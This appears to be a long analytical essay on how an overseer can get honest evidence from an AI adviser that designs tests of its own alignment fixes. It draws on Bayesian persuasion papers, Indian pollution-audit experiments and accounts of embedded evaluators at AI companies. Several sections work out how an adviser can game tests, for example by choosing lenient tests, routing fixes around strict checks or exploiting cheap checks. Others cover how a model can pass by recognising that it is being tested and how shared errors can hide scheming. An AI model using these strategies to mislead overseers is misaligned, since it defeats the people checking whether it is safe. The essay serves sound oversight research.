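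The paper illustrates this with two fixed tests. The stronger one passes 80% of working fixes and 20% of failing ones, and the weaker one passes 70% and 30%. The adviser can make a fix look promising enough that the overseer will adopt it if it passes the test, or so promising that the overseer will adopt it even if it fails. The first approach gets the adviser up to 1.6 adoptions per working fix against the stronger test and 1.4 against the weaker one. The second gets it 1.25 and 1.43, respectively. With no fixed test, it would get 2, which is how 30 working fixes in 100 became 60 adoptions.

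The table applies this method to the running example, with an adviser that wants adoption and can design any first test.

| Fixed tests that follow the adviser's own | How often the overseer adopts | Overseer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| Stronger test after one outcome, no test after the other | 60% | 0 |
| Stronger test after one outcome, weaker after the other | 45.6% | 0.08 |
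| Stronger test after both | 43.3% | 0.10 |
| Weaker test after both | 42.9% | 0.17 |
| Perfect test after both | 30% | 0.30 |

An overseer that gives every fix the stronger test is sure of at least 0.10, because it can ignore the adviser's stage and rely on the fixed test alone. It gets the same 0.10 if the fixed test comes first and the adviser designs the follow-up. The weaker test does better in the table because it leads the adviser to produce strong evidence of its own, but it guarantees nothing. If the adviser had no useful test to run, the weaker test would be worth 0 at this prior.

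The guarantee disappears when the adviser's own result decides which fixed test comes next. With the mixed pair, the adviser sorts the fixes into a promising fifth, of which 70% work, and a remainder, of which 20% work. It sends the promising group to the weaker test. A fix that fails this test still has a 50% chance of working, so the overseer adopts the whole group. The remainder goes to the stronger test, where passing raises a fix's chance of working to 50%.

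Su and colleagues proved that, for any prior, a fixed test after one outcome does not constrain the adviser if the other outcome leads to no real test. In the running example, the adviser sends every working fix and 3/7 of the failing ones down the path without a test. The demanding test then examines only fixes already known to be bad. The paper is meant for projects such as clinical trials and space missions, where a screening procedure decides whether to run one costly experiment. A laboratory that ran its most expensive evaluation only when the adviser's own screening called for it would be in the same position. To be sure of a benefit, the overseer has to put every fix through the imposed test, which means 100 tests for every 100 proposals.

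### Deciding which properties to test

A fix can do well in one respect and badly in another, so the adviser can also influence the decision by choosing which property to measure. Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025), in *Strategic Attribute Learning*, modelled a researcher who divides a fixed budget of tests among several independent properties. A decision-maker sees the results and picks a point on a scale, such as how widely to deploy a fix. The researcher's and decision-maker's ideal decisions are both weighted sums of the properties, but with different weights.

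The adviser leaves a property untested if the overseer gives it at least twice as much weight as the adviser does. Suppose the overseer gives safety a weight of 1 and the adviser gives it 0.5. If a test shows that safety is one unit better than expected, the overseer moves its decision by 1, which is 0.5 further than the adviser wants. Without the test, the decision would have fallen 0.5 short, which is just as bad for the adviser, so it gains nothing from testing. If the adviser's weight is below 0.5, the test leaves it worse off.

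If the researcher puts weight *r* on a property and the decision-maker puts weight *d* on it, the researcher's gain from learning about that property is proportional to 2*rd* − *d*². The researcher divides its tests as a single decision-maker would if their weight on each property were the square root of 2*rd* − *d*², or zero where that is negative.

For example, suppose the overseer cares equally about a fix's usefulness and its safety and is equally unsure of both. It has ten tests, and the noise in each has the same variance as the initial uncertainty about one property. The overseer would run five tests on each property. An adviser that shares the overseer's weight on usefulness but gives safety only 0.6 times as much weight would run about 7.3 tests on usefulness and 2.7 on safety. (The model allows fractions of a test.) If it gave safety 0.5 times as much weight or less, it would run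 all ten on usefulness. The variance of the overseer's ideal decision starts at 2. The overseer's own split would reduce it to 0.33, compared with 0.39 under the adviser's 7.3–2.7 split and 1.09 if all ten tests went to usefulness.

The overseer can therefore gain a lot just by dividing the test budget among properties, even if the adviser designs each test. This requires no extra tests, but the overseer does have to list the properties that matter, because a property missing from the list goes untested no matter who divides the budget.

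When properties are correlated, an adviser may avoid testing one it cares about because the overseer would also learn something about another on which they disagree. Benkert and colleagues also found that a researcher with uneven interests can be better than one with balanced interests. A researcher who cares at most half as much as the decision-maker about every property runs no tests, while one with a strong interest in a single property will at least test that property.

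### Drawing the tests at random

An overseer that cannot tell which test is best may still benefit from drawing one at random from a pool that contains good ones. Suppose half the tests are perfect and the other half are the lenient kind that pass 3/7 of failing fixes. An adviser with a bonus above 1 would always pick a lenient test, which is worth 0 to the overseer. A random draw is worth 0.15 on average, as long as the overseer knows which kind it has drawn. The adviser must have no influence over what goes into the pool, or it could fill the pool with lenient tests.

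A random draw can never beat the best single test, however, because its value is an average over all the tests in the pool. A decision-maker who trusted its own prior completely would therefore always choose a test rather than randomize. *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) argues that scientists insist on randomizing anyway because they have to convince a sceptical audience whose members start from different beliefs. This audience can also represent the experimenter's own doubts.

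Their experimenter gives a treatment to some of the people in a sample and then chooses one policy for everybody. For an alignment fix, the sample could be a set of tasks, each run on the model with or without the fix. The experimenter cares partly about the payoff it expects and partly about the payoff that the most pessimistic member of the audience expects.

A plan set in advance runs each task only one way, so either the fixed model or the original goes untried on at least half of the tasks. If it is the fixed model, a sceptic can believe that everything depends on how it would have done on those tasks, in which case the results are worthless. In the paper's example, such a sceptic expects the final decision to have a success rate at least 12.5 percentage points below that of the right decision, however many tasks there are.

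With a random split, the sceptic cannot predict which tasks will go untried. Banerjee and colleagues proved that the expected loss is then at most 1/√*N* for a sample of *N* tasks, whatever anyone believed beforehand. This is 5 percentage points with 400 tasks and 1 point with 10,000. In the example above, if the experimenter gives the sceptic's view half the weight, randomizing is certain to be better once there are more than 256 tasks.

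A chosen plan does better than a random one when the sample is small and the experimenter mostly trusts its own judgement, so an overseer that can do only three large training runs should probably choose them itself. If the overseer does randomize, the draw has to be truly random. Sorting by alphabetical order or time of day leaves a pattern that a sceptic can object to and an adviser could exploit. The overseer should also draw the tasks only after the adviser has submitted its fix. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an earlier paper by Maximilian Kasy assumed the other side sees the draw before it moves, which makes randomizing useless.

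### What a random draw costs in precision

A random split may, by chance, give the fixed model most of the easy tasks. The statistician who wrote as "Student" argued in 1938 that randomizing is often harmful because it can only make the groups less alike than the most balanced split would. Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design*, describe this dispute and offer a method that can be set anywhere between full randomness and close balance. Compared with a fully random split, it can reduce imbalance by a factor of roughly the sample size divided by the number of features to be balanced. With 1,000 tasks and 20 features, that is a factor of about 50. If the features are unrelated to the results, the extra balance brings no benefit and increases the worst possible error.

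A simpler method is to draw several random splits and keep the most balanced one. Banerjee and colleagues showed that the guarantee weakens slowly as the number of draws grows. If the experimenter picks the best of *K* draws, the loss is at most 2√(ln *K*/*N*). With 10,000 tasks and 100 draws, the limit rises from 1 percentage point to about 4.3.

This bound holds whatever the criterion for picking among the draws, so the overseer could draw 100 splits and let the adviser choose its favourite, and the loss would still be at most 4.3 points. The adviser could use what it knows about the tasks to improve the test, but could do only limited harm. The protection weakens if the adviser can keep asking for new draws until it gets one it likes, because with enough draws the choice is effectively no longer random.

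### Keeping benchmark tasks private

A random draw can also affect what the adviser works on. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an evaluator that scores AI models and a developer that trains a model to score well. The evaluator wants the model to do well on all the tasks that matter to society but knows only some of them, and the developer may know of others.

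If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for any others. If the evaluator says only that it will draw a task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might be in the set, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The evaluator therefore benefits when the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. When the tasks the developer expects match the ones that matter to society, the developer's best strategy is also the best one for society.

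Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark of exam questions. Their pool of 400 tasks drew on eight skills. The evaluator knew of only four of these skills, so it could use only 90 of the tasks. When the evaluator published its test, the developer's model stayed well below the best possible result, however many of the 90 tasks the test included. When the evaluator instead drew tasks at random and kept them private, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result. A developer that knew of fewer skills gained less.

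The advantage fades with repetition, because every published score reveals some of the tasks behind it. The researchers derived an upper limit on the resulting loss. With 400 tasks, this limit reaches a third of its maximum after 200 rounds if the evaluator reveals one task per round, and 94% if it reveals 32. Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes each score noisier. The evaluator can also keep finding and filling gaps in its coverage. In simulations of 200 rounds, the accumulated loss ranged from under 0.1 to over 7. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely added new ones, which the researchers note is how many benchmarks work by default.

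These results come from a model of an ideally rational developer and depend on what the developer believes. They also assume a supply of new tasks, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. To keep surprising the same adviser month after month, an overseer would have to write new tests much faster.

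### Auditing a random share of cases

If a reliable check takes too many resources to run on every proposal, the overseer can run it on a sample. Suppose the check shows conclusively whether a fix works, but the overseer can run only ten checks for every 100 proposals. The adviser's goal is to get fixes adopted, and it uses its 3/7 test, so 60 fixes pass and half of those work.

If the overseer picks ten of the 100 proposals to check at random, about three will be working fixes that it can adopt with confidence. Its other decisions still earn nothing on average, so the audit is worth 0.03 per proposal. But about four of the ten will be fixes that failed the adviser's test, which the overseer already knows are bad. If it picks all ten from the fixes that passed, about five will work, and the audit is worth 0.05 per proposal. A decisive check is most useful when a fix has an even chance of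 working, as every fix that passed the adviser's test does.

Neither audit changes the adviser's choice of test. Suppose an adviser has a bonus of 2 and gains 1 from each failing fix that is adopted. If the overseer checks such a fix, it rejects the fix and the adviser gets 0, the same as if the fix had failed its test. If the overseer doesn't check, the adviser gains 1. The adviser therefore never loses by passing a failing fix and usually gains.

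Penalizing the adviser for each failure that the audit detects changes this calculation. When the overseer audits a random 10% of all proposals, a failing fix that passes the adviser's test has a 90% chance of adoption and a 10% chance of detection, so a penalty above 9 makes the adviser's expected payoff from proposing it negative. If the overseer instead uses the same ten checks on the 60 fixes that passed, the chance of detection rises to one in six, so a penalty above 5 is enough. The adviser then prefers the perfect test, and the overseer's gain rises from 0.05 or less to the full 0.30. Unlike the punitive rule, this penalty doesn't require the overseer to know which tests the adviser could have run.

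The penalty must fall on something the adviser cares about, such as its training reward. An adviser that proposes the best available test will also be penalized when that test errs, so a very large penalty could discourage it from proposing fixes at all. Once the penalty works perfectly, audits find nothing, and if the overseer then stops auditing to save money, the adviser will go back to proposing the lenient test.

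### Two field experiments in India

Under a scheme dating from 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose, hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

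For these plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, and auditors earned more when their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed system responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

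The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat visits alone would be a weak incentive, they argue, because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. They also have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. This fits the calculation above, in which an audit without consequences leaves the adviser's behaviour unchanged. However, the auditors were falsifying results, which goes beyond design power. The closest parallel is an adviser that can choose who grades its work. Taking that choice away cost more in Gujarat, where the central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, compared with the about 24,000 rupees that plants reported paying under the old system.

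The same four economists found much less benefit from randomness in a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate at which an Indian regulator inspected a group of plants and required the extra inspections to be random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator found fewer extreme violators through the random inspections than through the ones it chose itself.

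When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers estimated from a model that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

A random draw ignores what the chooser knows, and in this case the chooser was acting in the public's interest. An overseer should therefore use its own knowledge to decide what to audit, as it does when it audits only fixes that have passed. In the running example, limiting audits to those fixes raises the value of a check by two thirds, less than the threefold difference in India. The case for ignoring the adviser's suggestions is stronger, because the adviser may know more than the overseer but have different goals.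 Some randomness is still useful within the group that the overseer targets. If it audited only the most ambitious fixes, the adviser could safely use lenient tests on all the others.

### When the AI can recognize a test

All of these defences assume that a fix behaves the same way in a test as in use. The pollution auditors could not rely on this, because they scheduled their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its filters or run its boilers more gently on the day. An alignment fix produces a trained model, which may behave well only during tests if it can tell them from ordinary work.

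Suppose the overseer imposes a test that would be perfect if no model recognized it. A fix that doesn't work then passes only if the model recognizes the test and changes its behaviour to pass. If this happens three times in seven, the overseer's test is no better than the one the adviser would have chosen.

Drawing the test at random from a pool offers little protection here, because a model only needs to detect that it is being tested, not which test it faces. If every test in the pool looks artificial in the same way, the model can recognize all of them. Kasy's assumption then applies, because the model sees the outcome of the draw before it decides how to behave. Private benchmark tasks have the same weakness if their style reveals that they are tests.

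Penalizing the adviser for every detected failure can make the problem worse. The adviser can avoid the penalty either by proposing fixes that work or by proposing fixes that fail only outside tests, and training would reward both equally. The overseer could make unannounced checks on samples of the model's ordinary work, but only after putting the fix into use.

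## The case for gathering independent evidence

The overseer can also investigate a fix itself, for example by rerunning the training, asking a second team to attack the resulting model, or bringing in outside experts. It can decide whether to do this for each fix, often after seeing the adviser's evidence, whereas with an imposed test or a random audit it settles in advance which fixes to examine. An adviser that expects such a *check* will design its own test differently, and this can help the overseer more than anything the check finds.

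### How a check changes the adviser's test

Suppose the overseer has a free check that passes 90% of working fixes and 20% of failing ones, with errors unrelated to those of the adviser's test. The fix still works with probability 0.3, and the adviser always wants it adopted.

The check can change the overseer's decision only if the adviser's evidence leaves enough doubt. If the overseer's belief that the fix works is below 2/11 (about 18%), even a passed check cannot raise it to one half, so the overseer rejects the fix. If the belief is 8/9 (about 89%) or higher, even a failed check cannot bring it below one half, so the overseer adopts the fix. Between these limits, the overseer follows the check's result.

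The adviser's best test moves the overseer to one limit or the other. In a batch of 100 fixes, the test picks out about 17, of which 15 work, and the overseer adopts all of them. About 15 of the other 83 also work. The overseer checks all 83 and adopts the roughly 27 that pass, half of which work. In total, the overseer adopts 44 fixes, compared with 60 if it had no check and 41 if the adviser ran no test.

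The 27 fixes that pass the check produce no net gain, so all of the overseer's gain comes from the 17 promising ones. That gain averages 0.13 per proposal, which is what the check is worth alone (0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.2). The adviser's test adds nothing because it never moves the overseer's belief outside the range where following the check is at least as good as any other choice. If each check subtracts 0.05 from the overseer's gain, the limits of that range move to 23% and 83%, and the average gain falls to 0.08, again the value of the check alone. The overseer then has to check 88 of every 100 proposals, so this protection slows nearly all of the research.

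In return, as with an imposed test, the overseer is sure of at least the check's own value, whatever test the adviser runs.

### Why a more expensive check can be better

The overseer's gain falls to zero as the cost of the check rises to 0.13. At a cost of about 0.136, the gain jumps to 0.19, which is more than the overseer gets from a free check.

The check wrongly passes one failing fix in five, and the adviser can exploit this when the check's cost is low. It can leave the overseer doubtful about most fixes, so that the overseer checks them and adopts some of the bad ones. If the check costs more, the overseer will use it only on more promising fixes, so this strategy yields fewer adoptions. Beyond a cost of about 0.136, the adviser does better by providing evidence strong enough that the overseer adopts without checking. At a cost of 0.14, the overseer must be at least 73% confident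 that a fix works to do so, and the adviser achieves this with a test that passes every working fix and about 16% of failing ones. The overseer then adopts 41% of fixes and never uses the check.

*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) finds the same pattern for a buyer with the same payoffs facing a seller who always wants a sale. The buyer can pay for a check that is right 80% of the time, and does better when the check is moderately priced than when it is almost free.

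A more accurate check can also leave the overseer worse off, as happened with imposed tests. The free 90/20 check gives the overseer 0.13, less than the 0.17 it got from the weaker 70/30 test.

*Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizotto, Rudiger and Vigier, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about bodies that approve applications. Cheaper or more accurate checks can lead applicants to disclose less and can lower the quality of approval decisions. The paper finds that the approver can help by committing to a simple testing rule. In the running example, an overseer with a free check could commit to using it only when it would be worth a cost of 0.14, which would raise its gain from 0.13 to 0.19. It would then face the usual temptation to break the rule, because it could check any doubtful fix for free.

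The higher gain also depends on whether the adviser has a useful test to run. If it doesn't, the overseer gains nothing from a check that costs 0.14, because the results are worth only 0.13.

### Checks that can be as thorough as needed

These reversals arise because the check has a fixed accuracy, which the adviser can exploit. The main model in Matysková and Montes lets the overseer buy any test, at a price proportional to the uncertainty the test is expected to remove. The adviser then has a best strategy under which the overseer never checks anything, because the adviser can build whatever the overseer would have found out into its own test for free, and the same decisions follow.

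The check still protects the overseer, because the adviser has to supply enough evidence to make checking unnecessary. One of their examples uses the running example's payoffs and measures uncertainty by entropy, as in information theory. If checking lowers the overseer's payoff by λ for each unit of entropy it removes, the overseer adopts without checking once its belief reaches 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)). At a prior of 0.3, the overseer's gain is 0.3 × (1 − e^(−1/λ)).

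With λ = 1, removing all doubt about a fix with even odds would cost 0.69. Information this expensive would be worth only about 0.002 to an overseer working alone, but the threat of gathering it produces a gain of 0.19. With λ = 0.5, these gains are 0.06 and 0.26.

A conclusive check with a fixed cost can have the same effect, because it has no errors for the adviser to exploit. If it costs 0.10, the overseer gains 0.27. If it costs 0.30, running it on every fix would use up its entire value, but the threat of running it still yields 0.17. The strongest case for independent evidence is that a laboratory that can settle doubtful cases conclusively may get much better tests from its adviser without delaying any research. The laboratory does have to keep the staff and computing power ready, and be willing to use them when the adviser's evidence falls short.

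Matysková and Montes proved that, with two possible truths and two decisions, making information easier to get never hurts the overseer in this model, as long as the adviser gains from persuasion and is not indifferent between its options. With more decisions, it can hurt. Their example can be read as a choice about a safeguard that is equally likely to be too strict or too lax. The overseer can leave the safeguard alone or move it one or two steps in either direction. If the overseer knew the truth, it would move the safeguard two steps, but the adviser wants it to move the safeguard only one. The overseer's loss is the square of the safeguard's distance from the ideal setting, so leaving the safeguard alone gives it a loss of 4.

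If the overseer cannot check, the adviser makes it 87.5% sure of the right direction. The overseer then has just enough doubt to take only one step, and its average loss is 2. As checking gets easier, an overseer this close to taking the second step would rather investigate further, so the adviser has to leave it less certain. The overseer's confidence can fall to 79%, which raises its average loss to about 2.7. Once checking is easy enough, the adviser can no longer prevent the second step, so it reveals everything and the loss drops to zero. A modest improvement in the overseer's ability to check could therefore leave it worse off, even though a large one would solve the problem.

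### When the overseer decides to check

The overseer might instead publish its own evidence before the adviser designs a test. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) studies a receiver that chooses between two actions using public information and whatever the sender discloses. The sender's best strategy is to reveal only whether the receiver's payoff from the action the sender wants is above a cutoff. The sender does worse as the public information becomes more precise. The paper also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the receiver's welfare to always rise or always fall as information improves.

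If the overseer publishes the result of the free 90/20 check in the running example, the adviser leaves alone the 41 fixes that pass. The 59 that fail include three that work, and the adviser designs a test that gets those three adopted along with three bad ones. The overseer adopts 47 fixes and gains 0.13, the value of its check. When the overseer publishes first, a more informative check can never hurt it, because it always gains exactly what the check is worth. But by publishing first, the overseer gives up the chance to threaten the adviser with a check.

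A laboratory may also have to book a check before the adviser's results arrive. In *Interim Information Acquisition in Bayesian Persuasion*, Miyahara and Tsujita analysed a receiver that sees how the sender's test works and must decide, before seeing the result, whether to buy information. The sender must therefore consider how much the check would be worth on average across the possible results. They found that as the cost or precision of the check increases, either side's payoff can rise over some ranges and fall over others.

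The table applies both kinds of timing to the 90/20 check. The entries are the overseer's expected gain after paying for any checks.

| Cost of the check | Check alone, no test by the adviser | Overseer decides after the adviser's result | Overseer decides before the adviser's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
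| 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

An overseer that decides early whether to run the check has to pay for it even on fixes that the adviser's own test will rule out, so an expensive check becomes a weaker threat. At a cost of 0.10, however, deciding early is better, because the adviser already prefers to make the check unnecessary. The overseer is unlikely to know the costs and error rates well enough to aim for one of these jumps. Making the check as conclusive as possible is probably safer, since that removes the errors that let the adviser exploit a cheap check.

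### Learning more by observing less

An overseer can also look too closely. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and wants it open either way. The manager also decides whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if the branch is viable.

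If the executive watches the investment decision, the manager of a failing branch will buy the equipment to make the branch look viable. The executive then learns nothing from the investment, so keeps every branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

Suppose the executive instead relies on a middle manager, who always reports "fine" if the branch manager has invested and otherwise reports "bad" half the time. The manager of a failing branch now does just as well by being honest and not investing, because the branch has an even chance of surviving and the manager avoids a pointless investment. Managers therefore invest only in viable branches. The executive closes half of the failing ones and is right five sixths of the time.

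Whitmeyer proved that this works whenever the receiver has two options and cares about the sender's behaviour only for the information it carries. The best filter then gives the receiver as much as it could get by committing to a decision rule. This is useful because an overseer may find it easier to stay uninformed than to keep a promise once it has the facts. In the same setting, learning something in advance never hurts a receiver that uses the best filter, though it can hurt one that observes everything.

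The result concerns senders who already know the truth, so it applies to an adviser that has privately tested a fix. Whether the adviser uses the fix in its own work could reveal what it found. If the overseer always acts on such signs, the adviser has a reason to fake them. The filter would fail if the overseer could see the records behind it, or if the adviser had no reason of its own to prefer the honest choice.

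### How people check an AI's answers

The value of a check also depends on how well people carry it out. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes by researching its answers online. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

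Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and gave a new estimate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always; its actual accuracy was 75%. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer.

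Participants were right 74% of the time without the AI's research questions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Someone who updates correctly should on average become less confident in a wrong answer. Participants' comments suggest that confidence rose because many treated a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The AI's research questions were of limited help, as experts judged that only 39% of those attached to wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

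Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. Everyone who did the research had already seen the AI's answer, so the experiment cannot show how much seeing it first contributed to the rise. The participants were not experts, and the researchers caution that specialists or stronger oversight methods might do better.

They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people and chatbots working alone. On exam questions that tested factual knowledge, conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers, and people did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy improves the average score, but it doesn't protect people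 once the AI knows more than they do on every question.

A simple precaution is for the overseer to order the check and have someone else carry it out without knowing the adviser's result. The overseer can then still choose which fixes to check, and the checker can't be swayed by the adviser's result. This requires more staff, and it works only if the checker can test the fix without reading the adviser's account of it.

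### When two pieces of evidence share the same errors

Having a second AI do the checking would save human time, but its errors may not be independent of the adviser's. Suppose the adviser runs its usual 3/7 test and 60 of 100 fixes pass, including 30 that don't work. The overseer then applies its 90/20 check to those 60. If the two tests' errors are independent, 27 working fixes and six failing ones pass both. The overseer can then be 82% confident in a fix that passes both tests, and gains 0.21 per proposal.

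Now suppose the check still passes 20% of all failing fixes, but all 14 of these also passed the adviser's test. A fix that passes both tests then has only a 66% chance of working, and the gain falls to 0.13. The check's overall error rate is unchanged, so the overseer could not detect the problem by measuring the check on its own.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem will be worse when AI agents produce the evidence. Agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, and would then inherit the same flaws. The people who review their work also share biases, and whole research programmes can rest on the same assumptions and methods. Human research has some of these problems too, but the researchers expect AI-generated work to be more correlated. Their argument is based on how the systems are built rather than on measurements of how often their errors coincide.

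One example is a set of ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, the true risk is much higher than they suggest.

In the running example, suppose each of ten studies passes 90% of working fixes and 20% of failing ones. If the studies were independent, ten passes would multiply the odds that the fix works by more than three million. But suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that they would pass any fix if it were false. Ten passes can then multiply the odds by at most ten. This raises the overseer's probability that the fix works from 30% to at most 81%, and further studies with the same assumption cannot raise that limit.

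These correlations can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, and that the correlations can change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every result that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the overseer would have to trust its selection, which is another form of design power.

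They mention one technique from safety engineering that may help, which is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other in a network of probabilities. The calculation above also suggests that an overseer gains more from one check with different assumptions than from many copies of the same check. A check by a different company's model, or by people using a different method, would avoid some of the shared causes, but not flaws that come from similar training data or widely held beliefs about how AI works.

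### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside them. These companies are like the adviser because they choose most of the tests of their own models, while the public and governments are like the overseer.

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some material relevant to its safety work because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Assessors can instead examine this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees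 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools.

As with Whitmeyer's middle manager, a company may show more to an intermediary that reports selectively than to the public, which then has to rely on the intermediary's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, left readers relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

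METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures prevent Anthropic from hiding that it withheld something, but they do not fully restore the protection that Kamenica and Gentzkow described, in which the overseer treats silence as bad news. A company would want to keep trade secrets whether they were reassuring or alarming, so readers can't tell whether a redaction conceals good or bad news. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important that others can examine it.

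Critics also question whether the assessors are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Revocation matters because, in the economic models, a check improves the adviser's tests only because the overseer can run it whenever the evidence is weak. If the company can end the access, the threat of a check is much less credible.

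The case for this kind of access is that testing a finished model leaves too much out. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Assessors who arrive just before release can't examine either kind of risk properly.

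OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use for signs that models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as limited in scope and says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

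OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised "employee level" access. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praised the choice of assessors and the value of the investigations. Limits on scope matter because a company that helps decide what an assessor may examine keeps some of its power over how the tests are designed.

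Transluce's project deals most directly with the choice of tests. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to find out how well those evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what the task was meant to measure.

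## The case for limiting which tests the AI may run

An overseer that imposes tests or checks results independently still has to do some testing itself. It can avoid most of that work by leaving the testing to the adviser and restricting which tests the adviser may run. Under a *ceiling*, the adviser may run only a test the overseer has chosen or a noisier version of it. Under a *floor*, the adviser's evidence must be at least as informative as the evidence from a test the overseer has chosen. A *list* names each permitted test.

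A floor on test strength has the obvious purpose of excluding weak tests. A ceiling can also help the overseer, even though it excludes strong tests, because an adviser that can measure less may also have less reason to make its measurements less precise.

### How a ceiling can improve the evidence

In *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, Ichihashi (2019) analysed ceilings for an overseer with two possible decisions. One example has three equally likely possibilities. For an alignment fix, these could be that it works, that it only hides the fault, or that it makes the model useless. The overseer gains 1 by adopting a fix that works and loses 1 by adopting either of the others. The adviser gains 1 if the overseer adopts a fix that works or only hides the fault, and loses 1 if the overseer adopts one that makes the model useless.

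If the adviser can run any test, it chooses one that passes both the fixes that work and the fixes that hide the fault. Half of the passing fixes actually work, which is just enough for the overseer to adopt them, so the overseer's expected gain is 0.

Now suppose the most informative test allowed shows whether a fix works but not how a failing fix fails. The adviser could still make this test less informative by letting some failing fixes pass. But it can't tell which of them hide the fault and which make the model useless, so it would pass an even mix of the two, which gains it nothing on average. It therefore runs the test unchanged, and the overseer gains 1/3, as much as it would with full information.

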